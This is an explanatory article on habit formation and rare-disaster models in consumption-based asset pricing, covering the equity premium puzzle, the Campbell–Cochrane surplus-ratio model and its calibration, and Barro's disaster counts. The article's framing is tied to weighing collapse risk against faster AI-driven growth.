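# Consumption habits, changing risk aversion and the cost of economic collapse, with an application to AI growth

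## What are habit, surplus consumption and risk aversion?

Consumption-based asset pricing explains the returns on shares, bonds and other assets by what their owners consume. Consumption means the goods and services that households use up in a year, and researchers usually measure it per head for a whole country. The standard theory fails to explain the large gap between average returns on shares and on safe debt. Two of the best-known fixes are habit formation, in which people value consumption only above a level they have grown used to, and rare disasters, in which investors fear a small chance of a very large economic fall. Because both are theories of how much people would give up to avoid losing consumption, they also bear on how much risk of economic collapse a society should accept in return for faster growth, including growth from artificial intelligence (AI).

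### Utility and a coin flip

A utility function, u(C), describes the satisfaction a person gets from consuming an amount C. Its slope, u′(C), is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, since an extra dollar matters more to someone who consumes little. This alone makes people averse to risk, because losing $500 lowers their utility by more than winning $500 raises it.

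How much more depends on how fast marginal utility falls. Most work in finance and macroeconomics assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ), so that u′(C) = C^(−γ)

The number γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. At γ = 1 the function becomes the logarithm. "Constant relative" means that a person's attitude to a gamble over, say, 1 percent of consumption is the same at every level of consumption.

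Someone who consumes $50,000 a year and has γ = 2 would pay $5 to avoid a coin flip that adds or removes $500. With γ = 35, they would pay about $86. If the stake rises to $5,000, the person with γ = 2 would pay $500 and the person with γ = 35 would pay about $4,075. Few people are that averse to risk. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, collected estimates of γ from portfolios, farmers' choices, life-cycle saving and business cycles, and nearly all lay between zero and two. They treated ten as a generous upper limit.

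Large values of γ also have an odd implication when losses are large. Halving consumption multiplies marginal utility by four when γ = 2, but by about 34 billion when γ = 35.

### How marginal utility prices assets

An asset that pays out when its owner is doing badly is worth more than one that pays the same amount in good times. Insurance is the obvious case: people buy it knowing that on average they lose money. Economists express the idea with the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the growth of marginal utility between two dates, adjusted for impatience:

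price today = E[M × payoff], where M = δ · u′(C next year) / u′(C this year)

Here E is the expected value and δ is the weight people put on next year's utility relative to this year's. M is high in states where consumption has fallen, so a dollar paid in those states adds more to an asset's price. Shares tend to lose value in those states, so investors will hold them only at a low price, which gives them a high average return. The reward for this risk is the equity premium, the average return on shares above that on safe short-term debt.

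The theory correctly predicts that shares return more than safe debt, but it predicts too small a gap. Mehra and Prescott reported that between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned 6.98 percent a year after inflation and short-term debt returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 points. Consumption per head grew by about 1.8 percent a year, with a standard deviation of only 3.6 percent. They built a model economy with the same consumption growth and tried every γ up to ten, keeping the cases in which the safe interest rate lay between zero and four percent. The largest premium the model produced was 0.35 points. They called the difference between this and the observed premium the equity premium puzzle.

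If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve and shares are a claim on consumption, the premium is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth. *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (Mehra and Prescott, 2003) puts that variance at 0.00125, so a γ of ten gives a premium of little more than one percentage point. Matching the historical premium takes a γ of about 48. Consumption growth was even less variable in the decades after the Second World War. *By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) puts its standard deviation in that period at 1.22 percent and finds that CRRA utility needs a γ of at least 41 to account for the postwar reward per unit of stock-market risk.

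Accepting such high risk aversion creates another problem, because γ in CRRA utility also measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy people expect to be richer later, and with a high γ they want to borrow heavily against that future, which drives up interest rates. Campbell and Cochrane calculated that with a γ of 41 and a δ no higher than one, the safe interest rate would be more than 90 percent a year. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they are anxious about the future. Mehra and Prescott found one combination that fits their longer sample, γ = 48 with δ = 0.55, but a small change in γ then changes the interest rate a lot, and a δ of 0.55 means that people care only 55 percent as much about next year as about this one.

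The size of the premium is uncertain because share returns are so volatile that even fifty years of data give only a rough estimate of their average. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Economic Perspectives* (1997), John Cochrane estimated a postwar premium of 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 13. He added that the United States may have been lucky, since investors in Russia, China, Germany and Japan lived through interruptions that long-run studies tend to leave out. Luck could explain much of the puzzle, but it would take considerable luck to explain all of it, because postwar consumption was so smooth that even a 3-point premium requires a γ of about 14.

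### Habit as a moving subsistence level

Habit models start from a familiar piece of psychology, that people respond less to a stimulus the more often it recurs. A person who has consumed $50,000 a year for a decade no longer experiences it as plenty, and compares this year with what has become normal. Economists represent that standard by a habit level X and let utility depend on consumption above it:

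u(C, X) = (C − X)^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

X works like a subsistence level that rises as people get used to consuming more. In Campbell and Cochrane's version, it follows consumption slowly, over years. When consumption falls back to an earlier level, people are worse off than they were at that level on the way up, because X has risen since then.

The idea of habit predates the equity premium puzzle. James Duesenberry's "relative income" model of 1949 tied a household's satisfaction to what other households consume. Suresh Sundaresan in 1989 and George Constantinides in 1990 applied habit to asset prices. Wachter (2002), in *Habit Formation and Returns on Bonds and Stocks*, credits both with showing that a high equity premium can coexist with low risk aversion. That result may depend on the period studied. Chapman (2002), in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*,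 traced the explanatory power of Constantinides's model to data from before 1948, when consumption growth behaved very differently. Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, assumed that people compare their consumption with the previous period's average, and found parameter values at which the premium is as large as in US data.

Abel divided consumption by the standard, whereas others subtracted the standard from consumption. This choice determines whether risk aversion can change. When utility depends on the ratio C/X, as Campbell and Cochrane point out, risk aversion stays constant, as it does under CRRA. When utility depends on the gap C − X, risk aversion rises as the gap closes. Investors seem to demand more for bearing risk in recessions than in booms. Cochrane (2017), in *Macro-Finance*, puts the variation at about the size of the premium,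 so that a premium averaging 6 percent is as likely to be 1 or 11 percent at any given moment. A theory with constant risk aversion and steady risks cannot produce that much variation.

An internal habit comes from a person's own past consumption, whereas an external habit comes from the past consumption of society as a whole, which no individual can change. Campbell and Cochrane chose an external habit partly for convenience, because people who take the habit as given don't have to consider how consuming more today will make them less satisfied with the same consumption later. Some evidence also supported this choice. People with an internal habit would raise their spending slowly after a windfall to avoid getting used to a high standard of living, but studies of household spending find that people spend windfalls quickly.

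Campbell and Cochrane suggest that people may take their external habit from a reference group of similar means. If everyone instead shared a habit only slightly below average consumption, the poor would consume less than the habit, where this utility function has no meaning. With separate reference groups, poor and rich households can exceed their own habits by the same percentage, and the economy as a whole then behaves as if it had a single typical consumer.

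### From habit to risk aversion

That proportional distance is the surplus consumption ratio:

S = (C − X) / C

The surplus consumption ratio, S, is the share of consumption that lies above habit. If S = 0.10, a tenth of consumption gives people utility and the rest only maintains the standard they take for granted. At S = 0, consumption has fallen to the level of habit.

Economists measure local risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function, −C·u″(C)/u′(C), where u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. Under CRRA this expression equals γ. With habit, holding X fixed because no individual can change it, the steps are:

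- marginal utility is u′ = (C − X)^(−γ);
- its rate of change is u″ = −γ (C − X)^(−γ−1);
- so −C·u″/u′ = γ · C/(C − X) = γ/S.

Curvature is γ divided by the surplus ratio, so even a modest γ can produce strong risk aversion when habit is close to consumption. In Mehra and Prescott's example, a subsistence level at 80 percent of consumption multiplies effective risk aversion by five. Habit is much closer to consumption in Campbell and Cochrane's model. They set γ = 2 and get a long-run surplus ratio S̄ of 0.057, which makes curvature 35.

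We can use the coin flip to express this in dollars. The rows below differ only in the person's habit. In each row, the person consumes $50,000, has γ = 2, and again gains or loses $500 on the flip.

| Surplus ratio S | Habit | Consumption above habit | Curvature γ/S | Payment to avoid the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no habit) | $0 | $50,000 | 2 | $5 |
| 0.10 | $45,000 | $5,000 | 20 | $50 |
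| 0.057 | $47,150 | $2,850 | 35 | $88 |
| 0.02 | $49,000 | $1,000 | 100 | $250 |

When S = 0.02, a coin flip over 1 percent of consumption puts half of the surplus at risk. If the surplus were exactly $500, losing the flip would leave this person at habit, where marginal utility is infinite, so this person would pay the full $500 to avoid the flip.

Curvature measures aversion to gambles over consumption in a single period. Gambles over wealth differ because a person can spread a gain or loss over many years. Campbell and Cochrane calculated that aversion to wealth gambles is about 80 at the long-run surplus ratio. This is higher than curvature because people in their model initially raise their consumption more than proportionally when their wealth rises. In Constantinides's model, consumption adjusts slowly to a change in wealth, so aversion to wealth gambles stays low even though curvature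 is high. Campbell and Cochrane object that such models require long-run consumption to be as volatile as share returns, when it is actually less volatile.

Cochrane acknowledges that the habit model still relies on high risk aversion to match the equity premium, the low and stable interest rate and the smoothness of consumption, and that no model has yet fully solved the puzzle as economists now state it. The model's advantage over a CRRA function with γ = 41 is that it separates risk aversion from the link between average growth and interest rates. That link depends on γ, which is only 2, while risk aversion depends on γ/S, so the model avoids the absurd interest rates that the CRRA function implies.

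Marginal utility is now (C − X)^(−γ), which equals (S·C)^(−γ), so the stochastic discount factor becomes M = δ (S′C′/SC)^(−γ), with primes marking next year's values. Suppose the surplus ratio starts at its long-run level and consumption falls by 1 percent while habit doesn't change. The surplus drops from $2,850 to $2,350, and marginal utility rises by 47 percent, compared with 2 percent without habit. Almost all of the fear of holding shares comes from the movement in S. Campbell and Cochrane say their investors dislike shares because shares do badly in recessions, and hardly at all because of the risk to the long-run level of consumption.

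The same mechanism explains why people dread recessions, which puzzles macroeconomists because the lost output is small compared with a few years' growth. The working-paper version of *By Force of Habit* concludes that economic fluctuations have important welfare costs if share prices reveal how people feel about risk.

Ordinary recessions reduce consumption by one or two percent. At the long-run surplus ratio, a sudden fall of 5.7 percent would eliminate the surplus if habit stayed unchanged, and the falls in historical disasters have been several times larger. If small recessions are this painful, how bad would a collapse be, and how much extra growth would justify risking one?

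## How does the Campbell–Cochrane model make risk aversion vary?

With γ fixed, risk aversion in a habit model changes only when the surplus consumption ratio S changes. Campbell and Cochrane therefore needed a rule for how S responds to good and bad years, and most of their results follow from the rule they chose. In that rule, S responds strongly to surprises in consumption, especially when S is already low, and then drifts back over several years.

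### The rule that moves the surplus ratio

The rule applies to the logarithm of the surplus ratio, s = ln S:

s′ = (1 − φ)s̄ + φs + λ(s)(Δc − g)

A prime marks next year's value, s̄ is the logarithm of the long-run ratio S̄, Δc is the change in log consumption per head, and g is its average. The surprise in consumption is v = Δc − g. Campbell and Cochrane assume that v follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that nobody can predict it. The risk in the economy is then the same every year, so any change in the reward for bearing it must come from preferences.

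The number φ (phi) lies between zero and one and measures persistence. If consumption grows at its trend rate, the gap between s and s̄ shrinks by a fraction 1 − φ each year. The sensitivity function λ(s) (lambda) determines how much a surprise in consumption changes s.

The model doesn't need a separate equation for habit, because X = C(1 − S) gives habit once consumption and S are known. When S is near its long-run value, log habit is approximately a weighted average of past log consumption, with weights that decline by the factor φ each year. Modeling the logarithm of S also keeps consumption above habit, whereas in many earlier habit models a bad enough year could push it below. However far s falls, S stays above zero.

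### The reward for bearing risk

Taking logarithms of the stochastic discount factor, M = δ(S′C′/SC)^(−γ), and substituting the rule for s′ gives:

ln M = ln δ − γg + γ(1 − φ)(s − s̄) − γ[1 + λ(s)]v

A surprise v affects marginal utility in two ways. The 1 in square brackets is the direct effect of the change in consumption, which is also present under CRRA utility, and λ(s) is the additional effect of the change in S. At the long-run surplus ratio, λ is about 16.5, so habit makes marginal utility 17.5 times as responsive to v as it would be with the direct effect alone.

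From this expression we can derive the largest Sharpe ratio in the economy. An asset's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, so it measures the reward per unit of risk. The steps are:

- Any excess return R must satisfy E[M·R] = 0, since investors could otherwise gain by buying or selling more of the asset.
- The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values plus a covariance, so E(R)/σ(R) = −corr(M, R) × σ(M)/E(M).
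- A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so no Sharpe ratio can exceed σ(M)/E(M).
- The logarithm of M follows a bell curve with standard deviation γσ[1 + λ(s)], which makes the maximum √(exp(γ²σ²[1 + λ(s)]²) − 1), or approximately γσ[1 + λ(s)].

Under CRRA, the corresponding maximum is constant at about γσ. For investors to demand more for bearing risk in recessions, λ must rise as s falls.

### Three conditions that fix the sensitivity function

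Many functions rise as s falls. Campbell and Cochrane chose among them with three conditions, the first of which concerns the safe interest rate. That rate equals −ln E[M], so the expression for ln M implies:

r = −ln δ + γg − γ(1 − φ)(s − s̄) − ½γ²σ²[1 + λ(s)]²

The third term reflects the wish to borrow. When s is below s̄, people expect their surplus to recover as habit adjusts, so they try to borrow against that recovery, which pushes the interest rate up. The last term reflects precautionary saving by people who fear a further fall, which pushes the rate down.

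Precautionary saving is negligible in most macroeconomic models but very large in this one. *The Habit Habit* (Cochrane 2016) illustrates the difference with consumption growth that has a standard deviation of 2 percent. The precautionary term, before the formula halves it, is 0.24 percent a year with risk aversion of 2 and 26 percent with risk aversion of 25.

Real interest rates in the United States have varied little and show no close relation to the business cycle, so the first condition is that the safe rate be constant. The two forces must then cancel at every value of s, which requires [1 + λ(s)]² to fall linearly with s, with a slope of −2(1 − φ)/(γσ²). The sensitivity function λ(s) must therefore contain a square root.

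The second condition is that habit be predetermined at the long-run surplus ratio, meaning that this year's consumption has no effect on this year's habit. It normally takes time for other people's consumption to change what a person is used to. From X = C(1 − S), the percentage change in habit for a 1 percent change in consumption is:

dx/dc = 1 − λ(s) · S/(1 − S)

Here x and c are the logarithms of X and C. Setting this to zero at S̄ gives λ(s̄) = 1/S̄ − 1.

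Habit cannot be predetermined everywhere, because a sufficiently bad year would then take consumption below habit. The third condition extends predetermined habit only to values near S̄, by requiring that dx/dc stay at zero for small movements of s. The slope of λ at s̄ must then be −1/S̄. The condition also ensures that habit never moves opposite to consumption.

The constant interest rate already implies a slope at s̄ of −(1 − φ)S̄/(γσ²). The two slopes agree only if S̄² = γσ²/(1 − φ), which completes the model:

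S̄ = σ√(γ/(1 − φ))

λ(s) = (1/S̄)√(1 − 2(s − s̄)) − 1 if s is below s_max, and 0 otherwise

s_max = s̄ + ½(1 − S̄²)

The cap s_max is the point at which the square-root formula reaches zero. Substituting λ(s) into the interest-rate equation turns the precautionary term into −½γ(1 − φ) + γ(1 − φ)(s − s̄). Its second part cancels the wish to borrow, leaving a constant rate:

r = −ln δ + γg − ½γ(1 − φ)

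At the long-run surplus ratio, the maximum Sharpe ratio is about γσ/S̄. Substituting the formula for S̄ simplifies this to √(γ(1 − φ)), which does not depend on the volatility of consumption. If consumption were twice as volatile, S̄ would be twice as large, people would be half as averse to consumption gambles, and the maximum Sharpe ratio would be the same. People's habit in this model is close to their consumption partly because consumption in the data is smooth.

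Cochrane calls the exact cancellation a "knife-edge" and says it made the rhetorical point that a model able to produce a perfectly constant interest rate can also produce a slightly variable one. In his teaching notes, *Habits*, he regrets leaving the variable version out of the main model. That version makes the interest rate a linear function of s and changes only the formula for S̄. Wachter estimated it in her 2002 study and found that the wish to borrow was somewhat stronger than precautionary saving. Interest rates were higher after a long spell of slow consumption growth, as her estimates imply.

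### The calibration

Campbell and Cochrane chose most of their parameters to match American data from 1947 to 1995. They simulated the model month by month and stated the parameters at annual rates.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption growth, g | 1.89% | Consumption data |
| Standard deviation of consumption growth, σ | 1.50% | Consumption data |
| Safe interest rate | 0.94% | Average real return on Treasury bills |
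| Persistence, φ | 0.87 | Persistence of the price–dividend ratio |
| Utility parameter, γ | 2.00 | Sharpe ratio of shares |
| Discount factor, δ | 0.89 | Implied by the safe interest rate |
| Long-run surplus ratio, S̄ | 0.057 | Implied by σ, γ and φ |
| Maximum surplus ratio | 0.094 | Implied by S̄ |

The price–dividend ratio is the price of shares divided by the dividends they pay in a year. The σ of 1.50 percent is higher than the 1.22 percent the previous section gave for the same period because official statistics average consumption over each year, which smooths it. Averaging the simulated data the same way lowers σ from 1.50 to 1.22 percent.

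The long-run curvature of 35 is γ/S̄. Both γ and S̄ depend on how shares behaved, not on observations of how people gamble. Impatience and expected growth alone would put the interest rate at about 15 percent, but precautionary saving lowers it by about 14 points, to about 1 percent.

### Slow years and fast years

Suppose S starts at 0.057 and consumption growth falls 2 log points short of trend. A log point is roughly one percent, so with trend growth of 1.89 percent this is a year of almost no growth. The bell curve in the model produces a year at least this bad about once in eleven. In annual steps:

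- The sensitivity at the start is 1/0.057 − 1 = 16.5, so s falls by 16.5 × 0.02 = 0.33. S drops to 0.041, and curvature rises from 35 to 49.
- The sensitivity is now 17.5 × √(1 + 2 × 0.33) − 1 = 21.6. In a second year of the same kind, 13 percent of the existing gap closes, leaving 0.29, and the new shortfall adds 21.6 × 0.02 = 0.43. The gap widens to 0.72, S drops to 0.028, and curvature reaches 72.

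Two years of stagnation have doubled curvature, although consumption has hardly fallen. A person who started out consuming $50,000 now consumes about $49,890, but habit has kept rising towards the earlier trend, from $47,150 to about $48,500, so the surplus has shrunk from $2,850 to less than $1,400.

The next table continues the example for a third year and compares it with years in which growth is 2 log points above trend.

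| Years elapsed | S after slow years | Curvature | Maximum Sharpe ratio | S after fast years | Curvature | Maximum Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 35 | 0.53 | 0.057 | 35 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 49 | 0.68 | 0.079 | 25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 72 | 0.82 | 0.091 | 22 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 111 | 0.96 | 0.092 | 22 | 0.12 |

The third fast year has almost no effect, because S is already near its cap of 0.094 and the sensitivity has fallen to about 3. Curvature can't fall below 21 however long a boom lasts, but it has no upper limit, because a run of bad years can push S arbitrarily close to zero. In Campbell and Cochrane's simulations, S is above 0.057 most of the time but occasionally falls far below it, so the model produces deep recessions without equally large booms.

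The maximum Sharpe ratio rises more slowly than curvature in the slow years. Curvature is calculated with habit held fixed, while the Sharpe ratio also reflects habit's response to consumption once S is far from S̄. After two slow years, a further 1 percent fall in consumption reduces habit by about 0.25 percent in the same year, and as S approaches zero, habit moves one for one with consumption. Habit also moves one for one with small changes in consumption at the cap, so the maximum Sharpe ratio there is γσ = 0.03, the value under CRRA with γ = 2, even though curvature is still 21. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to the price of risk when S is far from S̄.

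Recovery is slow because, with φ = 0.87, half of any gap in s remains after five years of trend growth. Someone whose curvature had reached 72 would have a curvature of 50 after five years and 42 after ten. During the recovery, people would want to borrow. Immediately after the second slow year, this would add about 19 percentage points to the interest rate if nothing offset it.

### How well the simulations match the data

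Campbell and Cochrane used the model to generate 500,000 months of artificial data. The equity premium was 6.64 percent and the standard deviation of returns was 15.2 percent, almost exactly as in the postwar data. This match was not guaranteed, because they had set γ to reproduce only the ratio of the two (the Sharpe ratio), which a premium of 0.43 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent would have matched equally well. The price–dividend ratio also varied as much as in the data. Results were similar when they modelled shares as a claim to dividends whose correlation with consumption was only 0.2.

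The model also reproduced the tendency for returns to be low in the years after share prices are high relative to dividends. A theory with constant risk aversion and steady risks does not predict this pattern. In the simulations, the price–dividend ratio explained 13 percent of the variation in excess returns over one year and 55 percent over seven. The corresponding figures were 18 and 65 percent in postwar data, but only 4 and 23 percent in data since 1871.

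Campbell and Cochrane's model produces high Sharpe ratios at long horizons, although they did not design it to do so. If the equity premium comes from fear of recessions, it should shrink at long horizons, because recessions end and an investor who holds shares for twenty years should care little whether the economy is in recession on the final date. The premium persists in this model because marginal utility depends on S^(−γ), which becomes enormous when S is close to zero. Although S always returns to its usual range, S^(−γ) has no finite long-run variance, and the chance of ever deeper recessions keeps investors afraid at every horizon.

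### The error in the published solution

Those extreme states also make the model hard to solve. The ratio of share prices to consumption depends only on s, but no formula for it exists, and the ratio at each value of s depends on the values s might take next. Researchers choose a grid of values of S, calculate the ratio at each one, interpolate between them, and repeat until the results barely change.

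Campbell and Cochrane used 17 grid points, the lowest at S = 0.0072. In *Solving models with external habit* (2005), Wachter repeated their calculation with about 1,000 points, many of them extremely close to zero. She also calculated prices a second way, by adding up the values of claims to consumption in each future period. The two methods gave different answers on coarse grids and the same answer on the finest one. Making the grid finer hardly changed that answer, which is good evidence that it is correct.

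| Annual figures | Campbell and Cochrane, published | Wachter, finest grid | US data, 1947–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium | 6.64% | 3.89% | 6.69% |
| Standard deviation of excess returns | 15.2% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Safe interest rate | 0.94% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Average price–dividend ratio | 18.3 | 34.7 | 24.7 |
| Standard deviation of log price–dividend ratio | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

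With the published parameters, the model therefore explains only about half of the volatility of share returns and a little under three-fifths of the premium. The results for the Sharpe ratio and the interest rate still hold because they depend on M over a single period, whereas small errors in the price ratio accumulate as the calculation repeats. The worked example above is unaffected because the formulas for S, λ and curvature do not use the grid.

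Later work supports Wachter's correction. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2018), in the *Appendix* to their study of bond and equity risks, use her method as the standard of accuracy for the original model. Several faster methods they tried gave economically very different answers. Chen, Cosimano and Himonas (2008), in *Analytic solving of asset pricing models*, found a related mathematical problem: the published parameters violate one of the conditions they used to prove that a solution exists. They could restore a solution by excluding extreme values of dividend growth. They then searched intensively but found no parameters with which the model matches both the historical equity premium and the Sharpe ratio.

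The version with a variable interest rate fits the data better. Wachter calibrated it to quarterly data for 1952 to 2004, with smoother consumption growth (a standard deviation of 0.86 percent), and obtained a premium of 5.65 percent and a volatility of 16.1 percent, against 5.21 and 15.9 percent in the data. These results barely changed with the grid. They show that a habit model can generate enough volatility when solved accurately, but they don't contradict Chen and colleagues, because Wachter used a different period and an additional parameter.

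Both versions still fail to match the data on extreme returns. Campbell and Cochrane described their simulated returns as having occasional crashes larger than the booms. But in Wachter's simulations the extreme returns are skewed slightly upwards, while in the data they are clearly skewed downwards.

### The historical record

Campbell and Cochrane also fed actual consumption data into the model and compared its price–dividend ratio with that of the American stock market over about a century. The predicted ratio fell in the sharp recessions around 1900, rose in the 1920s and again in the 1960s, and declined in the 1970s. The model did not match the early 1990s, when share prices rose despite slow consumption growth. It also predicted a larger fall in share prices than actually happened in the Great Depression, when consumption fell more than at any other time in the sample. Part of this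 overshoot may be numerical error, since the coarse grid exaggerated price movements in the main calibration.

In 2016 Cochrane made a simpler check, using a moving average of past consumption in place of the exact habit. Consumption rose relative to this average before the 2008 financial crisis and fell when share prices did. He also listed ways the model is too simple. It has a single source of surprises, so bad news about consumption always comes with a higher required return. In the data, news about dividends and changes in required returns are essentially uncorrelated. The model also implies that the price–dividend ratio contains all the useful information about future returns, but researchers have reported hundreds of other variables that seem to predict them.

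### Gambles over wealth

Cochrane's teaching notes have the warning "Not risk aversion!" next to the formula for γ/S. Most real gambles and most survey questions about risk concern wealth rather than a single period's consumption.

Economists measure aversion to such gambles with the value function V(W), the highest expected lifetime utility that a person with wealth W can achieve, holding fixed the state of the economy and everyone else's consumption. Risk aversion over wealth is the curvature of this function, −W·V″(W)/V′(W). Someone who plans well gets the same benefit from spending one more dollar as from saving it, so V′(W) equals the marginal utility of consumption. Taking logarithms of both and asking how they change with ln W gives:

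risk aversion over wealth = (γ/S) × (percentage change in consumption per 1 percent change in wealth)

At the long-run surplus ratio this product is about 80, as the previous section reported, so the initial percentage change in consumption must be roughly twice that in wealth. Because everyone else's consumption sets the habit, a windfall lets one person consume above it permanently. That person has less to fear from a recession, so they save less as a precaution and spend more at once. To pay for this, they accept a smaller increase in consumption in later recessions, when consumption is most expensive to secure in advance.

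Campbell and Cochrane calculated that risk aversion over wealth is 60 even when S is at its cap and reaches several hundred when S is very low. Like curvature, it rises as S falls, but it is always the higher of the two.

The relevant measure depends on who bears the loss. The figure of 80 applies to a private gamble, which leaves other people's consumption, and therefore the habit, unchanged. Campbell and Cochrane note that this figure plays no direct role in pricing shares, because wealth and the surplus ratio S move together in the economy as a whole. A recession lowers S for everyone and eventually lowers habit too. Neither 35 nor 80 can replace γ in a CRRA formula to value such a loss, because curvature changes during the loss. For a large and sudden fall, the result depends on how quickly habit adjusts.

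### How firmly the data fix curvature

Cochrane says he and Campbell proudly reverse-engineered the model. They knew which facts they wanted it to reproduce and looked for preferences that would do so. He considers this normal for a good economic model, but it leaves open whether other preferences would fit the same prices equally well.

Pohl (2016) proved in *External habit* that, for any stochastic discount factor that depends on aggregate consumption, one can construct an external habit that reproduces it exactly, even with a different γ. Asset prices show how strongly M responds when everybody's consumption falls, but not how much of that response comes from a person's own lower consumption and how much from the effect of other people's consumption on habit. Curvature measures only the first part, so asset prices do not identify curvature unless we also assume, for example, that habit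 is predetermined near S̄.

The choice between external and internal habit creates a similar ambiguity. Asset prices depend only on ratios of marginal utility at different dates, so they do not change if an internal habit lowers marginal utility by the same proportion at every date. Campbell and Cochrane recalculated their model with an internal habit and found roughly the same average premium and Sharpe ratio, although interest rates were higher and more variable and returns were less predictable. Marginal utility in the two versions was nearly proportional when S was close to S̄, but not when S was far from it. Cochrane adds in his teaching notes that models with the same asset prices can have radically different implications for policy and welfare.

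The period studied matters at least as much. In Campbell and Cochrane's longer sample, which begins in the late nineteenth century, the Sharpe ratio was only 0.22 and consumption growth had a standard deviation of 3.32 percent. A γ of about 0.7 is enough to match that Sharpe ratio. With these values and φ still at 0.87, the formula for S̄ gives a long-run surplus ratio of roughly 0.075, so curvature is about 9, a quarter of the postwar figure.

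Campbell and Cochrane acknowledged that a habit only about 5 percent below consumption may seem extreme. They had chosen the period with the smoothest consumption and the highest equity premium, and had not allowed for the possibility that American investors were lucky. They had also left out occasional extremely bad years, which would raise the premium even without habit. With a less demanding target, they wrote, the model could produce similar movements in share prices with a considerably larger average surplus of consumption over habit.

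## How do rare disasters explain the price of risk without habits?

Other economists built a theory on the extremely bad years that Campbell and Cochrane left out. They keep γ constant, usually at 3 or 4, and add a small chance each year that consumption falls by a quarter, a half or more. Someone with γ = 4 who consumes $50,000 would pay only about $10 to avoid the $500 coin flip, compared with $88 for a person with a habit at the long-run surplus ratio. But with γ = 4, halving consumption multiplies marginal utility by 16, so even a remote chance of it makes shares unattractive.

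### A small chance of a crash

The idea comes from Rietz's *The Equity Risk Premium* (1988). He took Mehra and Prescott's model economy, where growth each year was a little above or below average, and added the possibility of a crash. Growth returns to normal the year after a crash, but the lost consumption does not come back. Rietz searched for values of γ and δ that reproduce both the historical premium and the low safe interest rate. If a crash halves output and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, a γ of about 6.7 is enough. If a crash removes only a quarter of consumption, γ must be about 9, even if the yearly chance is 1.4 percent. If a crash destroys nearly all output, a γ close to 1 is enough.

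To see why such a rare event matters, compare shares with safe debt over a short period. Suppose that a disaster has probability p per year, that consumption and share prices both fall by the fraction b, and that safe debt keeps its value. Then:

- If no disaster occurs, marginal utility hardly changes and shares earn x more than safe debt.
- If a disaster occurs, shares lose b, and each lost dollar matters (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as it would in a normal year.
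- Investors will hold both assets only if the expected gain and loss balance, so x = p·E[b(1 − b)^(−γ)], where E averages over the possible sizes of disaster.
- Over a long period some disasters do happen, which lowers the average return on shares by p·E[b].

Subtracting the last amount from x gives the part of the equity premium that comes from disasters:

disaster premium = p · E[((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1) · b]

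Ordinary fluctuations add γσ², the small CRRA premium from the first section. The −1 in the formula removes compensation for the average loss, which is what an insurer making no profit would charge. The remaining premium compensates investors for losing money when they value it most. In Rietz's first case, halving consumption with γ = 6.7 multiplies marginal utility by 104, so the disaster premium is 0.001 × 103 × 0.5, or about 5 percent a year.

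The next table applies the formula to disasters of a single size with a probability of 1.7 percent a year.

| Fall in consumption | Rise in marginal utility, γ = 4 | Disaster premium, γ = 4 | Disaster premium, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 29% | 3.9 times | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 7.7 times | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 16 times | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| 64% | 60 times | 64% | 7.3% |

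The premium rises in proportion to the probability of a disaster but much faster than in proportion to its size, so testing the theory requires knowing how often very large falls happen. In *The equity risk premium* (1988), their reply to Rietz, Mehra and Prescott asked for more historical evidence before they would take the hypothesis seriously (quoted in Barro and Ursua, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, 2011).

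### Counting disasters

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) looked for every fall of at least 15 percent in GDP per head in 35 countries during the twentieth century, counting a decline over several consecutive years as one event. He found 60, after excluding five postwar demobilisations in which government spending fell but consumer spending mostly did not. Sixty events in 3,500 country-years is a probability of about 1.7 percent a year for each country, and he gives 1.5 to 2 percent as the plausible range. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent, close to the 31 percent fall in American GDP per head during the Great Depression.

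With γ = 4, the premium would be only 1.4 percent if every disaster were of average size. But the formula averages over disasters of all sizes, and the large falls dominate that average. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro 2007) reports that for these 60 events (1 − b)^(−4) averages 7.69 and (1 − b)^(−3) averages 4.05. The disaster premium is then 0.017 × (7.69 − 4.05 − 0.29), or 5.7 percent. When the formula is applied to each event separately, the ten falls of 45 percent or more, all linked to the Second World War, account for about 85 percent of the total, and Germany and Greece alone account for more than a third.

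Barro's 2006 estimate of the premium was lower, at 3.6 percent, because governments often inflate away their debts during wars, so "safe" debt loses value too. He assumed this happens in 40 percent of disasters. Companies also borrow, which concentrates risk on their shareholders, and with debt equal to half of equity the premium rises to 5.4 percent. The actual premium in the seven largest rich economies was about 7 percent. Without disasters, the same model gives a premium of 0.2 percent and a return on government debt of 12.7 percent, compared with 3.5 percent when disasters are included. Reducing γ from 4 to 3 lowers the premium on shares from 5.4 to 2.4 percent.

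In Barro's model, looking only at periods without disasters raises the measured premium by just 0.4 percentage points, so the luck that Cochrane suggests American investors may have had would explain little of it. Most of the premium compensates investors for the risk of disasters, and they receive it on average even when disasters happen as often as they expect.

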